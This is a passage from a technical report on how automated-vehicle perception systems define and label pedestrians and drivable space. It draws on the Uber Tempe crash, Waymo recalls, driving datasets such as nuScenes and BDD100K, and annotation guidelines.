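Passing a test with a walking adult also doesn't show that a system will detect other people. FMVSS 127 has no mannequin for any of the five people in the table. The 2023 proposal also left out cyclists, which a director of the League of American Bicyclists complained about in Streetsblog USA's *Feds Propose Automatic Braking Rule But It's Not Strong Enough, Advocates Warn* (2023).

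How quickly a car detects a pedestrian can depend on which way the pedestrian faces. Hsu's *Verification and Validation of Machine Learning Applications in Advanced Driving Assistance Systems* reports tests of eleven cars driving at 40 km/h towards a test pedestrian who crossed from either side, stood facing away or walked away from the car. Hsu counted the pedestrian as detected when the car gave a collision warning. Some cars took longer to detect a pedestrian who was not crossing, and the same car could behave inconsistently under different lighting. Hsu found no pattern shared by all eleven cars. A daylight test with a crossing dummy therefore gives only weak evidence about whether a car will detect someone walking along the road at night.

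The rules for these tests are still changing. FMVSS 127 gave manufacturers until 1 September 2029 to comply. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that in late November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to 1 September 2031. The extension is not final, although NHTSA's press release is titled *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. At the UN, a working group on emergency braking has agreed that testing cars against pedestrians at night is a priority, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. The group plans for its next series of amendments to enter into force in September 2028, with a transition of two to three years. These changes concern dates and lighting, so they do not widen the range of people the dummies represent.

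### What the label changes in the vehicle

The label first affects the predicted path. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h and a person with a bicycle is 30 m ahead, 3 m to the left of the car's path. If the software labels the person a cyclist, it will probably predict that they will continue along the next lane, so the car can keep its speed. If it labels them a pedestrian, crossing becomes a likely path. At a walking speed of 1.4 m/s, the person would cover the 3 m in about 2.1 seconds, while the car would travel about 30 m, so both would reach the same point at about the same time.

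Right of way can also depend on whether someone counts as a pedestrian. At a marked crossing without signals, the *Convention on Road Traffic* requires drivers to approach slowly enough not to endanger pedestrians who are using it or about to use it, and to stop for them if necessary. A British minister said in a 1991 parliamentary answer (*Highway Code*, Hansard) that drivers had to give precedence to pedestrians on a crossing, including those pushing bicycles. There was no specific provision for cyclists who had not dismounted, only a general duty of consideration on both sides.

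Clearance and speed follow the same pattern. Britain's Highway Code advises drivers to leave at least 1.5 m when overtaking a cyclist at up to 30 mph, but to leave at least 2 m and keep to a low speed when passing a pedestrian who is walking in the road. The minimum clearance therefore increases by half a metre when a woman gets off her bicycle and pushes it along the edge of the lane. A developer could avoid having to classify her by making the car leave everyone 2 m, which would work on a wide road but could leave the car stuck behind a cyclist on a narrow one.

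### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, at 9:58 p.m., a Volvo SUV hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was using the SUV to test its automated driving software, with a human operator at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

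The woman was not a borderline case. She was walking with both feet on the ground, and the one-foot rule, the European treaties, California's code and the English court would all make her a pedestrian. The software never did. It had four classes for moving objects: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist and "other", for unknown objects. The NTSB reconstructed what it recorded before the impact:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
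|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and other | Switched between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

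NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains how the classes produced these paths. The software gave each classified object a goal, so a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would normally get the goal of travelling along that lane. It then combined the goal with the object's earlier positions to predict a path. But whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions, and at most of the changes it predicted that the woman would stay where she was. Objects classed as "other" received no goal, and the software ignored them as possible obstacles unless they were directly in the car's path. The woman was walking steadily towards the car's lane all this time, and her successive positions would have shown this whatever class the software gave her.

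The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a pedestrian's path from observed speed, but only while it continued to class the person as a pedestrian. The *Vehicle Automation Report* states that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", and the NTSB gives this as the reason the software never classed her as a pedestrian. That explanation is harder to follow than the effect on her predicted path, because the same report describes how the software handled people it did class as pedestrians away from a crosswalk. Either way, the developers had built in an assumption about where people cross, and a requirement to "detect pedestrians" would not have revealed it.

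The wrong path predictions used up the time the car needed to stop. The software could brake at no more than 7 m/s² and could increase its braking by no more than 5 m/s² each second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach full force. Under those limits, a car at 72 km/h needs about 42 m to stop, so it had to start braking slightly more than two seconds before impact. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the software predicted that a bicycle would travel along the next lane, clear of the car. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when it could no longer avoid the collision within its limits.

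The software then did nothing for another second. Uber's engineers had added this pause, which they called action suppression, because they worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. When the pause ended, the software sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, because its design did not allow hard braking merely to make a crash less severe. The car hit her at about 63 km/h.

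Misclassification was one cause among several. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the victim's movement with that braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

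After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes, and removed the pause before braking. The company replayed the crash's sensor data through a version from September 2018. It reported that this version correctly classified the woman from about 88 m away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. Since the new version contained many changes, the replay doesn't show how much the retained history contributed.

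### The wheelchair user who moves backwards

In Tempe the software failed to find the right class. Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Toronto, has described a case in which better recognition of a class seems to have made things worse. She tested several machine-learning models that developers were building to guide automated vehicles through intersections. She presented them with a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet. All the models would have driven on and run her friend over.

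The developers told Treviranus that the models were immature and had not yet been trained on enough examples of people in wheelchairs. She came back after they had added more such data, expecting an improvement, but the models ran her friend over again, with greater confidence. She thinks the models had learned how wheelchairs usually move and so predicted that her friend would go the other way.

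This is an anecdote, not a controlled experiment, and the explanation is her inference. But it fits how estimates change with more examples. Laplace's rule of succession, a textbook estimate, gives an event that has not occurred in *n* trials a probability of 1/(*n* + 2) on the next one. After ten wheelchairs that all moved forwards, the estimated chance that the next will move backwards is 1 in 12, or about 8%. After a thousand, it is about 0.1%. A planner might slow down for a risk of 8% and ignore one of 0.1%, so the extra data could put this wheelchair user in more danger even though it makes the estimate more accurate for wheelchair users in general.

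Collecting more images is still worthwhile because existing datasets contain so few wheelchair users. Fernández Llorca and colleagues labelled more than 90,000 people in six driving datasets and found children, wheelchair users and users of personal mobility devices "extremely underrepresented". More images should help a detector find Treviranus's friend, but predicting her path also requires information about how she is moving. A tracker can detect within a few images that her wheelchair is rolling backwards. Developers then have to make sure this measurement outweighs what the model has learned about wheelchairs in general.

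## Defining drivable space and free space

A car that cannot brake in time for a wheelchair user may be able to steer around her, but only if there is room. Perception therefore has to identify space as well as objects. Space is harder to define because a street runs into driveways, verges and car parks without a break, and rain or a road crew's cones can make part of it unusable.

### Four meanings on one street

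Developers call a patch of ground drivable for at least four reasons: it can bear the car, the law allows the car to drive there, the car's route leads over it, or nothing is standing on it. "Free space" usually refers to ground with nothing on it, but *ROD* (2025), a paper on off-road driving, uses the term for ground that a vehicle can traverse.

Suppose a car is driving straight along a city street. To its right are a cycle lane, a grass verge and a driveway to a house. To its left, tram tracks lie flush with the asphalt, and beyond them a road crew has closed a lane with cones. The table applies if the city allows cars onto its tram tracks and cycle lanes only to cross them.

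| Patch of ground | Can bear the car | Lawful | On the route | Nothing standing on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car's own lane | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, up to the next car |
| Cycle lane | Yes | Only to cross it | No | Yes, until a cyclist comes |
| Driveway | Yes | For residents and visitors | Only if the house is the destination | Yes |
| Tram track | Yes | Only to cross it | No | Yes, between trams |
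| Closed lane | Not if the surface is fresh | No | No | Yes, between the cones |
| Grass verge | Probably, when dry | No | No | Yes |

Only the car's own lane has a yes in every column. The other patches are also empty, so a perception function would be correct to report them all as free, and a planner that relied on free space alone could drive down the cycle lane. Relying on lawful ground instead isn't safe either. If a child runs into the road while the verge is dry and empty, driving onto the grass may be the car's best option, but a planner that receives only lawful ground can't choose it.

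The survey *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi et al., 2026) calls a region drivable only if it is traversable, free of obstacles, geometrically feasible and compatible with the car's near-term motion. Legality is not one of these conditions, and the survey puts signs, traffic lights and markings that convey traffic rules in a separate category. It does list temporary construction as one reason ground that looks like road may not be drivable.

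The condition about motion can be made exact. *Real-Time Capable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving Using Reachable Sets* (2023) describes a planner that calculates which positions and speeds the car can reach by a given time within its limits on acceleration and braking. It then keeps the part that other road users do not occupy:

drivable area(t) = reachable set(t) ∩ free space(t)

A car travelling at 50 km/h that can brake or accelerate at up to 7 m/s² will be 10.4 to 17.4 m further along after one second. Empty asphalt 5 m ahead is free space, but it is outside the drivable area one second from now because the car will already have passed it.

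### What annotators and map-makers mark

Early systems used a network to label every pixel in the camera image as road or not road, producing a mask. Engineers score the mask with intersection over union, as they do for boxes, but count pixels. Pixels showing distant road cover more ground than those showing nearby road. If a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels sits 1.5 m above a flat road, a point that appears *n* rows below the horizon is 1,500/*n* metres away. If the network draws the far edge of the road five rows too high, the error is about 0.3 m when the true edge is 10 m away and 15 m when it is 60 m away. Both mistakes add the same number of wrong pixels if the edge has the same width in the image.

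BDD100K, a dataset of 100,000 videos uploaded by drivers in the United States, has a more elaborate label, which annotators applied to one frame from each video. *BDD100K* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) defines the "directly drivable" area as the lane the driver is in, where the driver has priority over other cars, and an "alternatively drivable" area as a lane the driver could move into. The two look the same and differ only in function. A lane that another vehicle occupies is not drivable, so the label combines occupancy, right of way and the driver's current position. On residential streets, which often have few lane markings, annotators judged the drivable area from the surroundings.

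Researchers who use the dataset change the label again. *Detecting Driveable Area for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) keeps the two classes separate but discards the images with no drivable area, about 4.5% of the total. A network trained on the rest has no examples where the correct answer is "nowhere". *YOLOP* (2021) merges the two classes, so its mask doesn't show whether the car would have to change lanes. The paper lists marking the opposite lane as drivable among "stupid mistakes", although that lane can support the car and may be empty.

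Developers can also take the drivable region from a map. *PhysWAM* (2026), a driving-model paper, uses every road-block, intersection and car-park polygon within 100 m of the car in the map from nuPlan, a dataset of recorded driving. The NAVSIM benchmark treats the same polygons as permissible ground. The polygons do not change when a road floods or a crew closes it, unless someone updates the map.

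*AffordDrive3D* (2026) bases its drivable-space label on the road surface that the car can lawfully reach. The label includes the ground behind annotated vehicles, so a van parked in the lane doesn't leave a hole, and a separate label marks objects the car might hit. BDD100K's annotators leave out occupied ground. A network trained on one of these datasets and scored on the other would therefore lose points around every parked van, even if it had learned its training dataset's definition perfectly.

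### Occupancy grids and driving corridors

An occupancy grid divides the ground around the car into cells, perhaps 20 cm square, and stores the probability that something occupies each one. A lidar beam that ends in a cell raises that probability, and a beam that passes through lowers it. In a simple version, each hit multiplies the odds by 4 and each pass halves them. A cell that starts at even odds reaches 16 to 1, or 94%, after two hits. Cells hidden behind a parked van receive no beams and stay at 50%, so developers must decide whether the planner may treat unknown cells as free.

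A basic grid treats all unoccupied ground as drivable, including the gaps between cones. *Improving Autonomous Vehicle Mapping and Navigation in Work Zones* (2023) instead marks a cell as empty only if recorded vehicle paths cover it, and marks every other cell as occupied. "Occupied" then means that no recorded vehicle drove there, so it includes verges and wet concrete but also some usable road.

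More recent networks predict a top-down map from camera images, and some also estimate ground that the camera cannot see. Zhao and colleagues list two 2026 networks, one that builds such a map from a single camera and one that adapts lidar masks to find free space. They regard occupancy as a direct interface to the planner, but an ambiguous one where objects hide the ground, the road has temporarily changed or its edges are faint. They also consider it an open challenge to evaluate whether a predicted region is useful for safe planning.

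*PhysWAM* defines obstacles as the boxes that annotators drew plus lidar returns between 0.3 m and 3 m above the local ground, excluding isolated returns. A kerb or a brick lower than 0.3 m therefore counts only if an annotator drew a box around it. The 0.3 m minimum keeps the road surface from counting as an obstacle, but the model may also learn to drive over unboxed debris below that height.

*Diffusion-FS* (Gupta, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the whole obstacle-free road from the corridors a car can take through it. Its method learns the corridors from driving logs, without annotators drawing them. For each image, it takes the path the car drove next, projects the car's footprint along that path into the image and cuts the projection off at the nearest obstacle. Different logs contain left and right turns at similar junctions, so the network can learn to propose both.

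On nuScenes, a dataset of real city driving, the method's corridors matched those recorded from human drivers with an IoU of 0.687, the best of three methods. But they went off the road much more than the corridors of a rival method whose IoU was 0.628. Their overlap with off-road areas was 0.21, against 0.022 for the rival.

The next table applies each definition to three cases. Some entries extend a definition to a case that its makers did not discuss.

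| Source of the label | Ground under a parked van | Empty oncoming lane | Flooded lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K annotators | Not drivable | Not drivable | Annotator's judgement |
| nuPlan map polygons | Drivable | Drivable | Drivable |
| *AffordDrive3D* | Drivable | Only if lawfully reachable | Drivable |
| Lidar occupancy grid | Not drivable | Drivable | Drivable or unknown |
| Grid of recorded vehicle paths | Drivable if vehicles drove there earlier | Drivable | Drivable if the paths predate the flood |
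| *Diffusion-FS* labels | Not drivable | Only if the recorded driver used it | Only if the recorded driver went through |

A team can keep these meanings apart by having the perception system output separate layers, such as surface type, legal status and occupancy. The planner can then combine the layers differently in normal driving and in an emergency, and testers can check each layer against its own requirement. *SDS++* (2024) instead gives each location a single graded value. It adds up the contributions of nearby objects and lines, then adjusts the total using assumptions from prior knowledge. This lets a planner prefer its lane to the verge without ruling the verge out, but someone has to choose how much worse the verge is.

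### Define the road and treat the rest as an obstacle

Because no one can list everything that might fall off a lorry, some researchers define the road and treat anything unexpected on it as an obstacle. Lost and Found, a 2016 dataset, contains images of small objects lying on the road, such as lost cargo. *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, a 2021 benchmark, defines two tasks and includes a version of Lost and Found along with two new datasets.

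In the anomaly task, the network must find objects that fit none of the classes in its training data, so a car in an unusual colour is not an anomaly. In the obstacle task, it must find obstacles, defined as any non-drivable region on the road, whether or not the region belongs to a known class. For the anomaly task, the researchers collected internet images of strange objects on or near roads. For the obstacle task, they placed objects on roads in Germany and Switzerland and photographed them in daylight and clear weather.

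Whether an object is an anomaly depends on the developer's list of classes. If a team adds a class for shopping trolleys, trolleys stop being anomalies, though they are as dangerous as before. The definition of an obstacle does not depend on this list, so it is a better basis for a requirement, but it relies on the word "non-drivable". In practice, the benchmark counts every object on the road ahead as an obstacle. *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) points out that these objects are not necessarily hazards. A detector that met a requirement copied from this rule would report a flattened cardboard box as an obstacle.

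The rule also does not cover dangerous ground such as deep water, which makes part of the road non-drivable but is not an object that someone has placed there. A good score on the obstacle task is therefore no evidence that a network can detect floods.

Scores on such benchmarks also depend on whether the scorer counts pixels or objects. Suppose a sofa covering 60,000 pixels and a brick covering 300 lie in the road. A network that finds only the sofa has a recall of 99.5% by pixels and 50% by objects. A requirement for small debris should therefore specify recall per object and a minimum object size.

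### The same ground with two right answers

Off the road there are usually no lane markings and few traffic rules, so whether ground is drivable depends mainly on whether it can bear the vehicle. That depends on the vehicle as well as the ground. A 1,500 kg car whose four tyres each touch the ground over 150 cm² exerts a pressure of about 245 kilopascals (kPa). A 5,000 kg tractor whose four tyres each touch the ground over 2,000 cm² exerts about 61 kPa. On a wet field that can withstand 100 kPa, the car will sink but the tractor will not, even though the tractor is more than three times as heavy.

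The tractor may also be able to pass over a rock that would hit the underside of the car. But if the only way out of the field is a gap 2 m wide, a car 1.8 m wide can leave and a tractor 2.5 m wide cannot.

An annotator who marks the field as traversable must therefore have a vehicle in mind, and a network trained on those labels will assume the same vehicle wherever it is used. Labels derived from recorded paths have the same limitation, since they show only where the recording vehicle could go.

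Developers can label the ground separately for each vehicle, or they can have the perception function estimate physical quantities such as slope, step height and gap width and compare them with the vehicle's limits. The second method lets them reuse the perception function in another vehicle by changing the limits. It works less well for firmness, which a camera cannot measure directly. Drivable space depends on the vehicle even on paved roads, because a lorry can drive through water that would stall a small car.

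### Poles, chains, water and cones

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has filed several recall reports with NHTSA after its cars drove where they should not have. The reports are short, but most contain enough detail to work out which meaning of "drivable" was missing.

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car in Phoenix hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in an alley. The poles there stood at street level inside yellow lines, according to The Drive's *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis to Give Telephone Poles a Higher Damage Score* (2024). In Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the company listed four conditions that together could lead to such a collision:

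- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
- Perception had given the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- No other object nearby would have made the car keep clear.

A Waymo car hit a utility pole in an alley. The surface could bear the car, and the map treated it as road, but the pole occupied part of it. The car had detected the pole, so a requirement to detect objects would not have revealed the fault. Safety researcher Philip Koopman suggested in *The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024) that the car could probably drive down the middle of the alley, and that the map made the area by the pole look like a safe place to pull over. Waymo changed the software and added hard edges around such poles to the map in all 672 vehicles.

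Chains and gates are a harder case. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 vehicles. NHTSA had cited seven collisions with chains or gates between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo supplied details of nine more. None injured anyone. Waymo attributed the collisions to how its software detected the barriers or responded to them, without saying which.

Even detecting a chain could be difficult with an occupancy grid. If a lidar's beams are 0.2° apart vertically, they are about 10 cm apart at 30 m, so most of them miss a chain 1 cm thick. Suppose one beam hits the chain and four pass through the same cell without hitting it. Under the simple rule above, the odds of occupancy become 4 × (1/2)⁴, or 1 to 4, and the cell counts as probably free. Even a perfect grid would mark only a thin line as occupied, and would not show that a chain across an entrance means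 drivers must keep out of everything behind it.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit, in San Antonio according to TTNews (2026). Waymo reported in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles, that the car detected potentially untraversable water and slowed down but did not stop. A test that covered only water detection, and not whether the system could determine if the road could still carry the car, could therefore have passed this car.

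As a temporary fix, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when the risk of flooding was high. Flooding was a problem again on 18 November, when several cars caused traffic jams on flooded streets, according to Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Waymo suspended its service that day, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026).

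In August 2023, a Cruise robotaxi drove into wet concrete on Golden Gate Avenue in San Francisco. Mihalascu (2023) reports in *Cruise AV Robotaxi Gets Stuck In Wet Concrete In San Francisco* that its front wheels sank in after a short distance. Fresh concrete is flat and empty, so it resembles a road in both a camera image and an occupancy grid, but it cannot support a car. Cones marked off the site, and workers with flags stood at each end of the block, according to Business Insider's *A driverless car in San Francisco drove right into wet concrete* (2023). If the software had treated the block as closed, it would not have needed to recognise the concrete.

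Closed freeway lanes are often paved and empty, so they differ from the lanes beside them only in that driving there is illegal. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six cases in April 2026 in which its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the zone or may have prioritised avoiding other hazards. In June it updated the software on every affected car.

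The problem returned in the autumn, with eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November by Waymo's count (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 6 November Waymo released an update to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars entered freeway lanes closed off with cones (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*).

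California barred Waymo from its freeways starting 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" into construction zones, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide and filed a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles. It reported no collisions or injuries from these events and was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Until it has one, its cars avoid closed freeway lanes by staying off all freeways.

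## Annotation guidelines as the working definition

Every label compared so far, whether for a person with a bicycle or the ground under a parked van, follows instructions in an annotation guideline. A safety engineer may write only "pedestrian" in a requirement, but an annotator has to decide whether to draw a box around a man in a wheelchair, so the guideline must specify how to label cases that the requirement leaves open. Developers then train and test the detector on the resulting labels, so the guideline is the definition they use in practice.

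### How an instruction reaches the score

*nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the nuScenes team discarded every box that contained no lidar or radar points, because the object was probably hidden or far away. Suppose 100 people are near the car in a test set and 8 of them return no points, so the ground truth contains only 92. If a detector finds 85 of them, its developers will report a pedestrian recall of 0.92, although it found 85% of the people who were there. The rule is reasonable, since a detector can't find someone its sensors did not register, but the reported figure leaves out hazards such as a child behind a parked van who returns no points.

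The same rule is too strict for a detector that uses only cameras. Annotators keep a box if the lidar registered the object, even when no camera did, so a camera-only detector loses points for missing objects it could not have detected.

Instructions also affect training through what annotators leave unlabeled. In ordinary training, a region without a box is an example of background. Annotators of nuScenes drew one box around a whole bicycle rack and did not label the bicycles in it, so a network trained on these scenes would learn to treat parked bicycles as background. According to the supplement to *nuScenes*, the paper that introduced the dataset, the team therefore removed all lidar points inside racks before training its lidar detector.

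That detector also shows how much a score depends on which labels count. Its average precision for bicycles was about 1%, but rose to 30% when the team scored only the boxes on roads and pavements. The paper's explanation is that bicycles elsewhere tend to be parked and partly hidden.

An outside company often writes the annotation instructions. Scale, the data-labelling firm that annotated nuScenes, says its contributions included deciding on the list of classes and developing the labellers' instructions. Fong and colleagues write that Scale's several rounds of quality checks are undocumented. Their team then checked the class and size of every tracked object and the position and orientation of every box, and found several missing annotations by watching videos of the scenes. An engineer who tries to trace the word "pedestrian" from a hazard to the trained network will therefore have to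 rely on a supplier's document and on checks that nobody outside the supplier can inspect.

### What a guideline contains

Scale's *Private Docs Introduction* lists the firm's standard labels for driving data, and its change log ends in 2021. Customers could ask for other labels. Each class has a short description with inclusions and exclusions. "Pedestrian with Object", for example, covers someone who is holding a baby or pushing a bicycle, but not someone with a backpack.

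The menu's classes overlap for people riding or pushing something with wheels. A skateboarder fits both "Pedestrian with Object" and "Wheeled Pedestrian", though the menu specifies that the two should be different. A man in a wheelchair fits both "Pedestrian with Object" and "Wheelchair". A mother pushing a pram shares one box with it under "Pedestrian with Object" but gets her own box under "Stroller". Two careful annotators could label the same street differently, depending on which entry they read first.

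A guideline must also settle how to draw a box around someone who is partly hidden. For camera images, Scale's annotators estimate the hidden part and include it in the box. Waymo's *Perception*, which documents the company's Open Dataset, describes camera boxes that cover only the visible part. Suppose a pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall in the image, and a parked car hides the bottom 60 pixels. The estimated box has an area of 4,000 pixels and the visible one 1,600, so their IoU is 0.4. At the common threshold of 0.5, if a detector learned one convention perfectly, its box for this person would be counted as wrong under the other.

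A minimum object size can exclude children at distances where adults are still labeled. Scale asks its customers to specify a minimum width and height in pixels for camera images, as well as the largest share of an object that may be hidden. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a minimum height of 40 pixels, annotators would label an adult 1.7 m tall up to 42.5 m away, but a child 1 m tall only up to 25 m. A team could then report high recall against a requirement to detect every pedestrian within 50 m, though its test set has no labels for children that small beyond 25 m.

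Some guidelines exclude whole areas from labeling. Both Waymo and Scale use "No Label Zones" for places such as the far side of a divided highway, and Scale's zones can include car parks, where people walk between vehicles. Waymo's scoring code requires users to indicate whether each detection overlaps such a zone.

Scale's annotators also skip reflections and pictures of people. They skip any object whose heading they cannot reasonably guess, which removes some of the hardest cases from both the training and test sets. *Writing labeling guidelines for autonomy and multi-sensor use cases*, a template from the annotation firm Segments.ai, offers a choice between leaving unclear objects unlabelled and marking them with an extra attribute. Adding the attribute takes more work, but it lets testers measure how well the detector handles unclear objects.

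For video, the guideline has to cover changes over time. When a cyclist gets off and walks, Scale's annotators end the cyclist's track and start a new one for a "pedestrian with object". A tracker trained on these labels would learn to treat this as one road user vanishing and another appearing in the same place. Uber's software in Tempe lost an object's history in much the same way.

### Who counts as a pedestrian in nuScenes

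The nuScenes annotators used 23 classes, including seven for people and the devices they travel in, but the detection benchmark scores only ten. According to the supplement to *nuScenes*, the team merged similar classes and then removed any class with fewer than 10,000 labels. It marked the removed classes as void, so detectors aren't penalized for missing those objects.

The counts below come from *NuScenes Dataset*, a data card (a dataset summary) that covers 1,166,187 of the 1.4 million boxes. Scale gives the same count for adults on its site.

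| Annotators' class | Boxes | Class in the detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 208,240 | Pedestrian |
| Construction worker | 9,161 | Pedestrian |
| Child | 2,066 | Pedestrian |
| Police officer | 727 | Pedestrian |
| Stroller | 1,072 | Void |
| Wheelchair | 503 | Void |
| Personal mobility device | 395 | Void |

Police officers count and strollers are void, even though the data contains more strollers, because the team merged classes before removing rare ones. In the opposite order, children and police officers would also have become void, and construction workers would have been close to the limit. Wheelchair users would have stayed if the team had merged them into "pedestrian". Merging the three void classes only with one another would not have kept them, because they have a total of 1,970 boxes, which is still too few.

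The 10,000-label rule does not explain every exclusion. The class for things people push or pull, such as carts, is void despite having 24,605 boxes, while trailers, with 24,860, are scored as their own class.

There is a good statistical reason for leaving out rare classes. Annotators labelled two images a second in 20-second scenes, so one person can appear in about 40 boxes. The 503 wheelchair boxes could come from as few as 13 people, so an average precision based on them would be a poor measure of how well the detector finds wheelchair users in general. But scarce data is not evidence that the detector finds them, and dropping the class hides the gap in the data from anyone who reads only the results.

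After merging, children still count toward the score but barely affect it. Adults make up about 95% of the boxes that count as pedestrians and children 0.9%, so a detector that missed every child but found everyone else would have a recall of 99.1%.

Marking a class as void can also make a detector worse at finding it. Suppose wheelchair users are marked void, and a detector finds 90 of 100 scored pedestrians and also draws pedestrian boxes around five wheelchair users. If the scoring program ignores detections on void objects, those five boxes don't affect precision. If it deletes void objects from the ground truth instead, the five boxes match nothing and count as false positives, and precision falls from 1.0 to 90 ÷ 95, about 0.95. A team could then raise its measured precision by training the detector to ignore wheelchair users.

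The mmdet3d toolbox, which researchers use to train 3D detectors, also merges adults and children in its code for nuScenes. A detector trained with the default settings can't distinguish the two, so a planner that should pass children more slowly has no label to act on.

The original 23 classes remain in the dataset, so a team can calculate recall for children or wheelchair users. Annotators also recorded posture, and the data card lists 13,939 boxes of people sitting or lying down. A safety case that cites a nuScenes score for pedestrians should at least add the recall for each of these groups and the number of different people it is based on.

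### A guideline that contradicts itself

*Mixed Signals*, a lidar dataset presented at the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2025, is unusual because its appendix reprints the full instructions that its annotators received. The appendix also has a table defining the ten classes for readers, but the table and the instructions differ on several small vehicles.

| Vehicle | Definitions for readers | Instructions for annotators |
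|---|---|---|
| Moped | Motorcycle or motorized bike | Portable personal mobility vehicle |
| Electric bicycle | Bicycle | Motorcycle or motorized bike |
| Electric kick scooter | Portable personal mobility vehicle | Motorcycle or motorized bike, if "scooters" includes it |

The published definitions class mopeds as motorcycles, but the annotation instructions group them with Segways. If annotators followed the instructions, a researcher who relies on the definitions would look for mopeds in the wrong category. Neither document mentions wheelchairs. Since a pedestrian is defined as someone travelling on foot, an annotator would have to either stretch that definition or call the wheelchair a portable personal mobility vehicle.

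The instructions also conflict over unclear objects. Annotators should leave them unlabeled under the general rules, but use an "unsure" category under the rules for drawing 3D boxes. The list of categories has no such entry. The section on edge cases is a table with columns for the case, how to handle it and an example, but its only entry is the word "Extreme" in the first column.

The conflict over unclear objects seems to have come from the document's default answers. Each question has a column for the customer's answer and another for the default that applies if the customer gives none. For both questions about unclear objects, the customer's answer is identical to the default. The two defaults contradicted each other, and apparently nobody compared them.

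The damage may be small. *Mixed Signals* tested detectors on three broad classes: vehicles, bikes and pedestrians. If mopeds are counted as bikes either way, the disagreement doesn't affect the score. The document's log of questions has only two entries, one about display colours and one about badly synchronised sensors, so annotators may also have settled difficult cases in conversations it doesn't record. The paper also reports rigorous quality control, but checking labels against a guideline can't show which class a moped belongs to if the guideline is wrong. *Mixed Signals* deserves credit for publishing the document, because unpublished guidelines may have the same faults.

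### Why guidelines stay incomplete

Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *RE for AI in Practice*, interviewed 20 people in 19 sessions between September 2024 and February 2025. The participants worked for six companies, including a car maker, its suppliers and a data-annotation firm, and for four research organisations in Europe. Their complaints fall under five headings: edge cases, ambiguity, changing requirements, inconsistency and limited resources.

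Edge cases came up in 16 of the 19 interviews. One data scientist thought it contradictory to want a guideline that is both concise and complete, which is consistent with Schwirten and colleagues' warning about long guides. A quality expert said that "edge cases defy standardisation", because each attempt to define them uncovers more exceptions. One unclear case was whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian, which nuScenes settled by merging the two categories.

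Even a rule that sounds clear can be ambiguous. One researcher gave the example of an instruction to mark only the visible parts of an object, which annotators may interpret differently. Teams also change rules during a project. One participant described adding a new property and sending finished batches back for correction. If some batches aren't sent back, the dataset contains labels made under two definitions, and a detector trained on it learns a mixture of the two.

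Labels often become inconsistent because of differences between people, as when a supervisor changes an annotator's label because the two read the rule differently. A machine-learning expert also said that annotators sometimes don't know why they are labelling certain things. Knowing the purpose helps them with cases the guideline omits. For example, the list of classes alone may give an annotator no basis for deciding how to label a moped, but knowing that the labels will train a system to predict movement gives them some.

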